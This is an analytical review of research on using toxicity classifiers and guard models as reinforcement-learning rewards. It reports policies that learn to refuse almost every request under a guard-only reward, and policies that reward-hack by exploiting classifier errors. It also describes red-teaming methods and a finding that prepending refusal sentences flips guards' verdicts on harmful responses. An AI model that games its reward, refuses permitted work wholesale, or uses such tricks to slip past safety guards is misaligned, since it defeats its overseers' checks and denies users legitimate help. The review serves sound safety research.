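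A brief search found filters trained on human attacks but no steering classifier trained on them, so it is unclear whether such data would help with steering. In the closest attempt, a side project, Ziegler and colleagues tried to get a language model to write attacks. They used FUDGE and PPO to push it toward snippets that two injury classifiers, trained on somewhat different data, scored very differently. The model often produced harmless snippets that one classifier wrongly flagged, rather than injuries that the other missed, and its outputs lacked variety. The researchers abandoned the approach without collecting rigorous data, so its failure isn't evidence that the classifiers were robust.

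Human attacks may also be poorly suited to training a classifier for steering. Because FUDGE's classifier learns from unfinished texts, the insult about houseplants would produce examples such as "I've owned" and "I've owned houseplants with", both labelled as insults, though harmless comments can start the same way. A collection of attacks contains many insults that begin innocently, so a classifier trained on it would probably overestimate how often such openings lead to insults and steer the generator away from them. The developer could reduce this problem by adding harmless comments with the same openings, in realistic proportions.

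### When the remaining alarms are mostly false

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared filtering with steering and found that false positives were a serious problem. They tried three ways to make a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic. The first was to remove training documents that scored too high on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The second was to sample up to four continuations and stop at the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. The third was PPLM, which steers the generator by adjusting its internal states at each step to lower the predicted toxicity.

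The researchers measured the share of toxic prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Steering alone lowered this share from 87% to 76%, while the output filter alone, which chose among only four samples, lowered it to 31%. Combining the output filter with the strictest training filter lowered it to 8%, and adding steering didn't lower it further.

Human raters also found the text less toxic, and methods with lower average Perspective scores generally got lower toxicity ratings from people. But after the strongest interventions, the raters found most of the texts that Perspective still scored as probably toxic to be harmless. In one of the filtered models, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

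The share of false alarms can rise even if the classifier's errors stay the same. Suppose that 50 toxic texts and 10 harmless ones score high among 1,000 outputs. If an intervention removes 90% of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, 5 toxic and 10 harmless texts remain, so the share of false alarms rises from one-sixth to two-thirds. Lowering scores further would then mostly remove harmless text. For this reason, Welbl and colleagues doubted that human readers would find the model any less toxic if its scores fell further.

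Filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially text about marginalized groups and text in African American English. Welbl and colleagues also prove that average prediction loss can stay low despite such damage. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of outputs, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the increase is at most 0.023, even if the classifier rejects every text about female actors.

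Asking annotators only for unsafe texts that the classifier misses would not correct this kind of error, and might make it worse, as it did for Dinan and colleagues. Vidgen and colleagues' two-sided collection seems better suited to steering, because its harmless examples resemble hateful ones. Neither study used its classifier to steer a language model.

The human evaluation was also better suited to finding false positives than missed toxicity. Raters saw 300 samples from each system, with high-scoring texts overrepresented. They therefore probably saw few toxic texts with low scores, which are the ones an optimizer would exploit.

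### Classifiers that generate images

Image research shows more directly how adversarial training can change the result of optimization. An ordinary image classifier learns to minimize its average loss L on labelled images. In adversarial training, an algorithm first looks for the small change δ to each image that raises the loss most, and the classifier then learns from the altered image. The training objective becomes

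minimize the average of max L(x + δ, y) over all small changes δ,

where x is the image and y its label. The change is small enough that the correct label stays the same.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used adversarially trained classifiers to generate images. To make a picture of a zebra, the researchers drew a random starting image from a distribution fitted to zebra photographs. They then used gradient ascent to repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raised the "zebra" score, while staying within a set distance of the starting image. The results contained recognizable objects. The network design was standard, but the adversarial training was essential.

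With an ordinary classifier, changes too small to see can change the prediction, so an image can get a high "zebra" score without looking like a zebra. Earlier researchers who generated images from ordinary classifiers had to add constraints to make the images look natural. Adversarial training thus made the score itself a much better target, and a developer would hope for the same from a hardened text classifier.

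Still, the images were worse than some of their scores suggested. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they achieved an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. They did much worse on Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain the gap by saying their samples are "essentially adversarial examples", which can also fool other classifiers. A second classifier may therefore share the first one's errors even after adversarial training, and give poor outputs high scores.

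Accuracy was a poor guide here too, since the classifier behind the ImageNet pictures labelled only 45% of images correctly. Adversarial training makes a classifier resist small changes, but it doesn't always stop it from learning the wrong feature. When Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn horses into zebras, some robust classifiers seemed to rely on the background instead of the animal.

The analogy between these image classifiers and a text classifier trained on human attacks is limited. In image training, an algorithm attacks every training image using gradients, which the later generation process also uses. Human annotators supply a few thousand examples, which they find by thinking about what a person might write. The image results therefore support training against the optimizer's own kind of search more than they support collecting human attacks. Text also has no obvious equivalent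 of a change too small to see, since one word can turn a compliment into an insult. Even an image classifier whose gradients produce recognizable objects can still make errors on images that differ from its training images by more than the small changes it learned to withstand.

Ziegler and colleagues trained all four versions of their injury classifier, including the baseline, with slight computed perturbations of the inputs. Contractors with the rewriting tool still fooled the baseline in 13 minutes on average.

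## How have classifiers built from human attacks behaved as rewards?

Policies trained against classifiers built from human attacks have sometimes learned to produce text that those classifiers badly misjudge. The clearest case is the hate speech classifier from the fourth round of Vidgen and colleagues' project, called the Dynabench classifier after the platform where annotators attacked it. When used as a reward, it scored a chatbot's polite refusals as hateful. It seemed to work well in other experiments, although some of the published results are weaker than they look. None of the experiments compares such a classifier with a matching one trained on static data, so they show how these classifiers fail but not whether they fail less than others.

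The experiments use the classifier's score as a reward in two opposite ways. To make a language model less toxic, a developer rewards it for text that the classifier scores as harmless, and the policy may learn to write hateful text that the classifier misses. In automated red-teaming, the policy writes prompts for another language model, called the target, and earns a reward when the classifier labels the target's reply hateful. That policy may learn to elicit harmless replies that the classifier wrongly flags. Most of the evidence comes from red-teaming, so it bears more on false positives than on missed hate.

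### Making a language model less toxic

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* is a guide to TRL, the company's reinforcement learning library. The policy continues prompts of 10 to 15 tokens, chosen because they sound somewhat toxic, and the Dynabench classifier scores the continuations.

The classifier produces one raw output, or logit, for the label "neutral" and another for "toxic", and the "neutral" logit is the reward. The guide's developers also tried the probability of "neutral" and the logarithm of the toxicity score, but training converged more smoothly with the logit. A likely reason is that the classifier gave four unmodified models average toxicity scores of only 0.008 to 0.02, so a policy rewarded with the probability could hardly have increased its reward. The logit keeps the policy learning but lacks the protection that a bounded reward offers.

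Using only one of the two logits as the reward creates another weakness, because the probability depends on the difference between them. Suppose a change to a text raises the "neutral" logit from 4 to 5 and the "toxic" logit from −4 to 5. The reward rises, but the probability of "neutral" falls from almost 1 to 0.5. The two logits probably move in opposite directions on ordinary text, but optimization can lead a policy to unusual text.

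The developers tested the trained models on toxic comments from Wikipedia, taking 400 samples from each model. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.115 for the model with 125 million parameters, from 0.188 to 0.092 for the one with 2.7 billion, and only from 0.170 to 0.151 for the one with 6 billion. The drop for the 6-billion-parameter model is less than one standard error, and the drop for the 2.7-billion-parameter model is about five standard errors, based on the spread of the scores and assuming the samples are independent.

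The guide measured toxicity with the metric from Hugging Face's evaluation library but doesn't name the classifier behind it, so it is unclear whether the classifier that provided the reward also scored the results. If it is the Dynabench classifier, the results show only that the proxy reward rose on new prompts, which would also happen if the policy had learned to exploit the classifier. The guide reports no human ratings, and it recommends that later work check the fairness and diversity of the outputs.

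A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found one further use of the Dynabench classifier as a reward. *RL-IF* (2026), which traces the influence of training data in reinforcement learning, trains a 2.7-billion-parameter model on the same "neutral" logit. To guard against reward hacking, it scores 200 continuations with a separate classifier. Using a separate classifier is an improvement, but this one comes from a toolkit for Danish and the prompts are in English, so its scores may be a poor check.

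### Provoking a model into hateful replies

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) used the Dynabench classifier to train a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for red-teaming. The reward was the classifier's probability that the target's reply was toxic. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues added rewards for prompts that differed from earlier ones, because ordinary reinforcement learning kept producing the same few. Against Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning settled on one question about how two groups of people differ.

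The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. At the optimum, if one prompt's replies score 0.01 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other prompt rises by a factor of about 22,000. Such a weak penalty does little to stop a policy from exploiting small errors, though a separate penalty on gibberish ruled out some of the strangest prompts.

Hong and colleagues recognized that the policy might have overfitted to the Dynabench classifier, so they compared that classifier's scores for Dolly's replies with those of two other toxicity classifiers and found correlations of 0.95 and 0.92. They also had GPT-4 label 3,000 replies from each red-teaming method as toxic or not. Against GPT-4's labels, they report a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.81 for the Dynabench classifier. They conclude that the policy did not overfit to a single classifier.

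The published table of agreements and disagreements supports a weaker conclusion.

| | Dynabench classifier: not toxic | Dynabench classifier: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

These percentages give an F1 of 0.81 only if harmless text counts as the class to be detected. For toxic text, which the policy was meant to elicit, precision is 0.53, recall is 0.87 and F1 is 0.66. By these figures, GPT-4 judged harmless nearly half of the replies that the classifier flagged as toxic. This is somewhat uncertain, because the reported precision and recall match the table only if the classifier and GPT-4 are also swapped. If the table has the two models' labels the wrong way round, precision for toxic text is 0.87 and recall is 0.53, but F1 is still 0.66.

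The lower precision is more striking because GPT-4 was told to count anything impolite, scary or likely to make someone uncomfortable as toxic. The paper's examples also include at least one clear false positive, a plain statement of how male and female anatomy differ, which the classifier scored above 0.5.

High correlations with other classifiers don't rule out such errors, because the classifiers may make the same ones. The correlations also cover all the replies together, including many near-duplicates from the more repetitive methods, so agreement on a few types of reply could raise the correlations a great deal.

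### Refusals that score as hate

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a more obvious failure. Lee, Kim and colleagues used the Dynabench classifier when the target was GPT-2 or Dolly, but switched to Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, for three chat models with safety training. They explain the switch in an appendix.

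In an experiment described in the appendix, the researchers trained a policy to attack the chat version of Llama 2, using the Dynabench classifier as the reward. The policy learned to write prompts that Llama 2 refused, with refusals that the classifier still scored highly. Three of the four printed examples ask for ways to harm groups with made-up names, and the fourth asks for a video about Nazis. Each time, Llama 2 politely declined and named what it wouldn't do, such as giving advice on harming living beings. The Dynabench classifier scored these refusals between 0.72 and 0.96 for toxicity, while Llama Guard scored them between 0.00 and 0.02.

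The training method, a GFlowNet, aims to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of searching for the single best one. The reward rises with roughly the tenth power of the toxicity score, so a prompt whose refusals score 0.96 is about 680 times as likely to be sampled as an equally natural prompt whose replies score 0.5. A few refusals misjudged as toxic are therefore enough to draw the policy toward prompts like those that produced them.

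Lee and colleagues report the same reward hacking with two other training methods, against both Llama 2 and Gemma, a small chat model from Google. The methods were REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and Hong and colleagues' novelty-seeking method. Since the problem occurred with three quite different methods, the cause is probably the classifier rather than any one algorithm. However, the appendix doesn't report how often the hacking occurred, so the only direct evidence is four examples.

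This error would also matter to a developer trying to make a chatbot safer. If the reward is the probability of "not hateful", a refusal that the classifier scores at 0.96 for hate earns a reward of only 0.04. The chatbot would learn to avoid refusals that name the harm, and perhaps to change the subject instead. On the forum from the earlier example, a model might lose reward for writing "I won't help you insult immigrants".

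The Dynabench classifier probably also missed a hateful reply. GPT-2 responded to one prompt by claiming that men can't succeed at the United Nations, and the classifier gave the reply a hate score of 0.00. A policy rewarded for low hate scores could write such sentences without penalty.

### Why the same classifier seemed to work in one study and fail in the other

A plausible explanation is that the targets produced different kinds of text, though neither study tests this. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote hateful entries and harmless ones that resembled them. Some of the harmless entries may condemn hate, but the annotators had no reason to imitate a chatbot declining a request. A classifier trained on their work could easily learn to treat violent verbs next to a group's name as hate, and so mislabel a refusal that repeats the request. Dolly and GPT-2 had no comparable safety training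 and rarely refused, so the policies attacking them had few chances to exploit this error.

How easily the target can be provoked into truly hateful replies probably also matters. False alarms make up a larger share of flagged text when truly toxic text is rare, as with Welbl and colleagues' detoxified models. A policy attacking a well-defended target may therefore get nearly all its reward from false alarms, which makes the classifier look much worse than it does with an easily provoked target.

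Another experiment by Hong and colleagues fits this explanation. They attacked the chat version of Llama 2 and scored its replies with a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-written text about social groups. They report 196 prompts that led to toxic replies. But the replies printed in the paper are polite, and most of them say the question makes no sense. The classifier scored these replies between 0.51 and 0.99, and it gave 0.99 to one explaining that cats can't be friends with people.

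Training on the Dynabench data did not prevent a classifier from misjudging a cautious chatbot, but a classifier with very different training data made the same error. The error is therefore not specific to classifiers trained on human attacks.

The same paper describes a small trial in which 16 people made 100 attempts to provoke Llama 2, none of which led to a reply that scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that automated red-teaming finds failures that people overlook. The printed replies suggest instead that the people tried and failed to get toxic replies, while the policy, which was rewarded for high scores, found harmless replies that the classifier overrated. A developer wouldn't have learned about those errors from a set of human attacks.

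The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. If the table of GPT-4's labels is correct, the Dynabench classifier already produced many false positives on Dolly's replies. Those false positives were mixed with replies that really were toxic, so the average results still looked good.

### How much the comparison with Llama Guard can show

Llama Guard's low scores for the refusals don't show that its training data make it a safer target in general, because it differs from the Dynabench classifier in several other ways. It has about 7 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many, and a larger model may understand refusals better. Meta trained it to judge conversations with chatbots, in which refusals are common, while the Dynabench classifier learned from separate entries written to resemble online hate speech. Llama Guard can also use the prompt to interpret the reply, and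 a refusal is easier to recognize next to the request it declines.

The examples also favour Llama Guard because the policy had searched for prompts that the Dynabench classifier would misjudge, and nothing had searched for Llama Guard's errors. Any second classifier with somewhat different weaknesses would probably look better than the Dynabench classifier on the resulting text.

In the main experiments, Llama Guard was both the reward and the judge for the chat models, so we can't tell from the reported success rates whether the policies exploited it. Against Gemma, REINFORCE had a 98% success rate with nearly identical prompts, and the researchers' full method, which retrains the policy on the best prompts the GFlowNet finds, had an 85% success rate. One of the full method's successes is a prompt about mixing drugs into pills. Gemma's reply reads like an ordinary description of pharmaceutical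 manufacturing, but Llama Guard scored it at 0.92.

Weak optimization may also explain some of the apparent resistance. With Llama Guard as the reward, the novelty-seeking method found no successful prompts against Gemma or Llama 2, so its policy neither exploited Llama Guard nor found any real failures.

### Rewards from provoked chatbot conversations

Researchers have also used as rewards classifiers trained on Xu and colleagues' Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which people goaded chatbots into unsafe replies. The largest experiment is in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which trained a 1.4-billion-parameter classifier on the dataset. The classifier provided the reward for a policy that attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind language model. The policy was another copy of Gopher, which wrote questions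 to start a conversation.

The reward is −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the chatbot's reply is offensive. It has no upper limit, and rises from 2.3 at r = 0.9 to 4.6 at r = 0.99 and 6.9 at r = 0.999. Perez and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight α between 0 and 1 and the reinforcement learning loss a weight of 1 − α. They tried three values of α.

| Questions from | Replies that the classifier called offensive | Distinct three-word sequences in the questions |
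|---|---|---|
| Gopher without training | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Gopher fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Human annotators | 11.7% | 69.1% |

With α at 0.4, the policy succeeded about as often as the human annotators, and its questions were somewhat less varied. With α at 0.3, it succeeded more than three times as often, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

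The form of the reward helps explain why a small change in α had such a large effect. Suppose two questions are equally likely before training, and replies to the first always score 0.99 while replies to the second always score 0.9. If we ignore some rescaling that the researchers applied during training, the first question becomes about 32 times as likely as the second at the optimum with α = 0.4, and about 215 times as likely with α = 0.3. If the reward were the probability itself, the first question would be less than 1.3 times as likely as the second in both cases.

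It is hard to tell whether the policy exploited the classifier. The policy did find a real weakness in the chatbot, which sometimes replied that it would use invisibility to spy on people, an answer many readers would find objectionable. But the 42.3% comes from the classifier's own labels, so it measures the proxy reward. For replies drawn out without reinforcement learning, the classifier's most confident labels look sound, since the printed examples are mostly insults or talk of killing people. There is no similar list for the replies that the reinforcement learning policies drew out.

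Perez and colleagues also found that automated questions led the chatbot to use phrases that hadn't come up in the human annotators' conversations. Of the 100 noun phrases in its replies that most often went with an offensive label, 37 do not appear in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. The classifier had to judge those phrases by generalizing from other text. It may have done so correctly, but undetected errors are most likely on phrases like these.

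One of the classifier's errors came from how people collected the data. The human always spoke first, so every odd-numbered message was by someone trying to provoke a chatbot, and those messages were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the chatbot's. The classifier therefore learned to use a message's position as evidence of whether it was offensive. When Perez and colleagues added "Hello" to the start of each conversation, the policy's question moved from first to second, and the share of questions that the classifier called offensive fell by a factor of 3.5.

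The policy couldn't exploit this shortcut, because the reply it needed the classifier to flag always came second. A policy that controlled the length or layout of a conversation might have been able to. Adversarial collection can therefore add shortcuts as well as remove them, and annotators who always follow the same procedure are unlikely to notice the added ones.

*No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023), a smaller replication, reached a similar result. It trained a GPT-2 policy with about 770 million parameters against the chatbot BlenderBot, with rewards from Xu and colleagues' own classifier, which had also been trained on Wikipedia comments. The classifier labeled 68.9% of BlenderBot's replies to the best policy offensive, but 83% of that policy's questions contained the same sexual word.

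The policy's starting point seems to have determined much of this. The word was already common in the questions used to fine-tune that policy, which succeeded 42% of the time before reinforcement learning. Another policy, fine-tuned on more varied questions, was trained with the same classifier as its reward, and its success rate rose only from 3.7% to 4.2%. The repeated word therefore shows only that reinforcement learning strengthened a pattern that already worked, not that the classifier was unusually vulnerable to that word. As in the larger experiment, the same classifier was used both as the reward and to measure success.

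### Training the classifier on the target's own output

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a controlled comparison of training data, although none of its classifiers was trained on human attacks. The researchers wanted to find prompts that would make a version of GPT-3 write false statements, and trained three sets of classifiers to recognize falsehoods.

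The first set of classifiers was trained on CommonClaim, a dataset of 20,000 statements that the researchers sampled from GPT-3 and paid people to label as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The second set was trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. The third was trained on the CommonClaim statements with labels from ChatGPT. For each set, the researchers then trained a GPT-2 policy to write prompts whose completions the classifiers would label false, with an added reward for varied prompts.

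| Training data | GPT-3's original statements called false | Completions called false after training | What the completions were like |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 statements, human labels | 30% | 74% | Political claims resembling misinformation |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic text and descriptions of violence |
| GPT-3 statements, ChatGPT labels | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or strings resembling computer code |

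The policy raised the proxy reward in all three cases. But Casper and colleagues saw no tendency toward falsehood in the completions from the second and third cases, and concluded that those classifiers were easier to hack.

CommonClaim differs from CREAK in both its labels and the origin of its statements. A classifier with only "true" and "false" labels has to put a violent fragment in one of those classes, while the CommonClaim classifiers could label it "neither". The third case used the same GPT-3 statements and the same three labels as CommonClaim, but the policy still hacked the classifier, so neither the source of the text nor the extra label was enough to prevent this. ChatGPT's labels matched the human labels on only 54% of the statements, which suggests that careful labelling mattered a great deal.

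A developer who chose among these classifiers by accuracy would probably have rejected the ones that worked best as rewards. The classifiers trained on human labels recognized only 44% of false statements and 19% of those labelled "neither". The CREAK classifiers correctly classified 75% of the false claims in their test data, and those trained on ChatGPT's labels 63%. These figures come from different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable.

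Even the successful case is uncertain. Many of the political completions are garbled fragments, and the researchers judged whether they were false by reading examples rather than by having people label a sample. Because CommonClaim contains hardly any false statements about politics, they infer that the classifiers had generalized well. The policy may instead have moved to a subject on which the classifiers had little training and gave unreliable scores.

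In a separate experiment on toxic text, which had a better test of success, Casper and colleagues used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human judgement. It labelled 80,000 sentences from a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, and the researchers trained new classifiers on those labels to serve as the reward. The original classifier labelled 31% of completions toxic after reinforcement learning, compared with less than 1% before, so optimizing against the new classifiers had also raised the original classifier's score. This depended on the reward for varied prompts. Without it, the policy repeated a couple of common words, and the original classifier labelled none of the completions toxic.

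## What happens when a guard model trained on red-teaming data is the reward?

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. When Alibaba's Qwen team rewarded a policy only for responses that the team's guard model labeled safe, the policy learned to refuse almost every request in a test made up mostly of harmful ones. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing largely prevents this, but judges then disagree about how safe the answers are. In one experiment, a policy also seems to have exploited a known weakness of the guard that rewarded it. None of these experiments compares a guard trained on human attacks with a matching one trained on static data, so they don't show how adversarial data collection would change these results.

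### How developers gather the training data

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the fullest account. The Qwen team assembled 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, some from people and many from language models. For each category of harm, language models expanded seed prompts, partly by writing safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, such as a question about making a cake and one about making a bomb. Like Vidgen and colleagues' perturbations, these pairs are meant to stop a classifier from relying on single words. Chat models with safety training rarely write unsafe replies, so the team got those from models without it. Several Qwen models then voted on most of the labels.

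One later step slightly resembles an adversarial round. The team split the data in half, trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half, and applied them to the other half. They gave a text a third label, "controversial", if the two classifiers disagreed about it. This procedure finds texts that are hard to classify, but only among those already in the collection. The report describes no stage at which people wrote new text to fool the guard.

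The other guards are harder to assess. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset that includes plain harmful prompts and adversarial ones that disguise a harmful request. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that developers often take the harmless responses for such datasets from models with safety training and the harmful ones from models without it. Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 dataset adds 5,200 safe responses by Google's Gemma 2. Some are direct refusals, while others explain the harm, offer different help or steer the conversation elsewhere. Meta has not disclosed the makeup of Llama Guard 3's training data.

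As far as these accounts show, no guard was repeatedly attacked by people and retrained, as the classifiers of Dinan and colleagues and Vidgen and colleagues were. The attacks in guard data mostly target chatbots.

That difference matters because a reward scores the response. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to break into a car and disguises the request as dialogue for a film. The disguise makes the prompt hard to classify, but if the chatbot replies with a numbered list of steps, the reply is easy to classify. A hard response would give the same help in a form that the guard misclassifies as safe, and optimization pushes a policy toward such responses. A guard could be trained on thousands of disguised prompts but few responses of this kind. Disguised prompts do add some variety to the responses, since a request for film dialogue tends to get film dialogue in return.

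### The Qwen3Guard experiment

In October 2025, the Qwen team used the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B, a chat model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The team tried two rewards. The first depends only on the guard:

r = 1 if the guard labels both the reasoning and the response "safe", and 0 otherwise.

The second adds a helpfulness score w from a separate reward model, WorldPM:

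r = min(−10, w) if the reasoning or the response is unsafe,

r = min(−5, w) if the response is a refusal,

r = w otherwise.

The training prompts were all harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of plain and disguised requests. Qwen3-4B first wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because the policy would learn little from them. This left 6,700 training samples for the model with its reasoning mode off and 13,700 with it on.

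The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. The team judged the results with WildGuard and a much larger chat model, Qwen3-235B, rather than Qwen3Guard itself. The table shows the results in percent with reasoning mode off. The last column is the win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated comparison of chatbot answers.

| Policy | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
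|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Guard as the only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Guard, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

The report doesn't say which prompts the refusal rate covers. If it covers all 2,210, the policy with the guard as its only reward must have refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless ones. Its scores on tests of mathematics, coding and science barely changed, so it didn't refuse everything. It seems to have learned to refuse whatever resembled the training prompts.

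The 5.3% in the last row is also unusual for a safe model that faces mostly harmful requests. The second reward penalizes every refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, so the policy has to find replies that engage with the request without helping. The penalty can also make it worthwhile to risk a harmful answer. Suppose WorldPM scores an answer to a harmful prompt at 2. The policy gets 2 if the guard passes the answer and −10 if the guard catches it, while a refusal gets −5 at best. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the guard passes more than 42% of such answers.

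The two judges' verdicts don't show whether the policy exploited the guard. They differ by 11.6 points after training with the second reward, but they differed by 17.2 points before training, so training did not create the gap. The kind of failure did change, however. Before training, WildGuard passed at least a third of the responses that Qwen3-235B judged unsafe. Afterwards, it passed at least 86% of such responses. The policy may have learned to write unsafe text that guards miss, or training may have removed the obvious failures first.

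### Why better data would not cure blanket refusal

Blanket refusal is a kind of reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, counts refusals of harmless requests among the main forms of hacking in safety training. But the guard correctly labels a refusal as safe. The problem is that the objective leaves out helpfulness, as it does for the forum policy that answers everything with "Thank you for your comment".

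Training the guard on human attacks could even give the model more incentive to refuse, because the guard would catch more of the harmful answers that used to pass. Unlike Llama Guard, the Dynabench classifier misjudged polite refusals, and training it on examples of them could correct that error.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran into the same failure with a different classifier in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on harmful prompts, with a reward based on a moderation service's harm scores. The reward soon stopped rising, the responses became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. They solved this by adding harmless prompts and scoring the answers to those with a separate reward model for helpfulness. When they varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% with the same safety classifier,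 larger shares made the model safer but also made it refuse more. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) also scores responses to harmful and harmless prompts by different criteria to prevent blanket refusal, but it uses GPT-4o as the judge instead of a guard.

### Guard rewards with added terms

Other researchers have since used Qwen3Guard as a reward and added their own terms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, train a model to look up written safety rules when it needs them. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5. A safe response to a prompt that only sounds harmful earns 0.5, plus 1.0 if it complies with the request, so a refusal gets a third of the full reward. They also penalize invented rules, faulty lookups and bad formatting.

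Training Qwen3-4B to imitate examples from a larger model first raised its average safety score from 66% to 96%, but also raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to 16%. Reinforcement learning then brought refusals back to 6% and raised safety to 99%. Qwen3Guard also scored these results, so they mainly show that Qwen3-4B learned to score well with Qwen3Guard on new prompts.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that rewrites prompts to disguise them against a defender that answers them. The defender gains 1 if Qwen3Guard labels its response "safe" and loses 1 if the label is "unsafe" or "controversial". It gains another 0.5 for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses 0.5 for doing the reverse. Unlike the Qwen team's second reward, this one makes refusing a harmful request the best choice. Half of the 30,000 training prompts are harmless,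 and training uses no KL penalty.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of disguised prompts from WildGuard's test set fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, and the model still answered about 94% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for needless refusals. The 14-billion-parameter version did less well, with its compliance on XSTest falling from 93.6% to 88.8% and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 falling from 38% to 31%.

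The choice of prompts matters as well as the reward. The 7-billion-parameter defender trained without an attacker still complied with nearly all of XSTest, but with only half of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble attacks. With the full method, it complied with 97% of those prompts.

The attacker in *MAGIC* only searches for prompts, and it earns reward when a guard that stays fixed throughout flags the defender's response. It loses points when the guard misses a harmful response, so it has no reason to look for the guard's false negatives.

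A comparison of two judges suggests that this may matter. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, plain prompts succeeded against the original 7-billion-parameter model 25.0% of the time according to Qwen3Guard and 25.6% according to GPT-4o. After training, the rates were 1.9% and 13.4%. Wen, He and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's stricter and more finely graded scores. That doesn't fully explain why the gap opened only after training, which would also happen if the model had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard. But the 14-billion-parameter model doesn't show the same pattern, since the judges already differed by about 8 points before training and differed by about 6 afterwards.

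Qwen3Guard has also served as the reward for a policy that attacks another model. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that an attacker trained only to maximize Qwen3Guard's score could elicit replies that earned a high reward but had little to do with the harmful request it was meant to pursue. The method therefore gives no reward to prompts that stray too far from the original request. This is another omission from the objective that relabelling the guard's data would not fix.

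Judging a policy with a second guard may not reveal exploitation either, because guards tend to make the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial safety classifier called Jev on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev passed 30 of them with high confidence. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If its errors were independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three.

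### Refusal language as evidence of safety

In August 2026, Feng and colleagues identified an error that several guards share. Of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, 10,651 are refusals, and all of these are labelled harmless. In the training data for a guard called GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. The labels may all be correct, but these examples include almost no responses that combine a refusal with harmful content, so a guard trained on them can learn to treat refusal language itself as a sign of safety.

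To test this, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to responses that people had labelled harmful, without changing the harmful content. They tried three refusals and counted how often at least one changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. For comparison, they also tried three sentences that don't refuse anything. The table shows the results on WildGuard's test set, as a percentage of the harmful responses, when the added sentence came at the start of the response.

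| Guard | Training data | Verdict changed by a refusal | Verdict changed by another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Almost all refusals labelled harmless | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Almost all refusals labelled harmless | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
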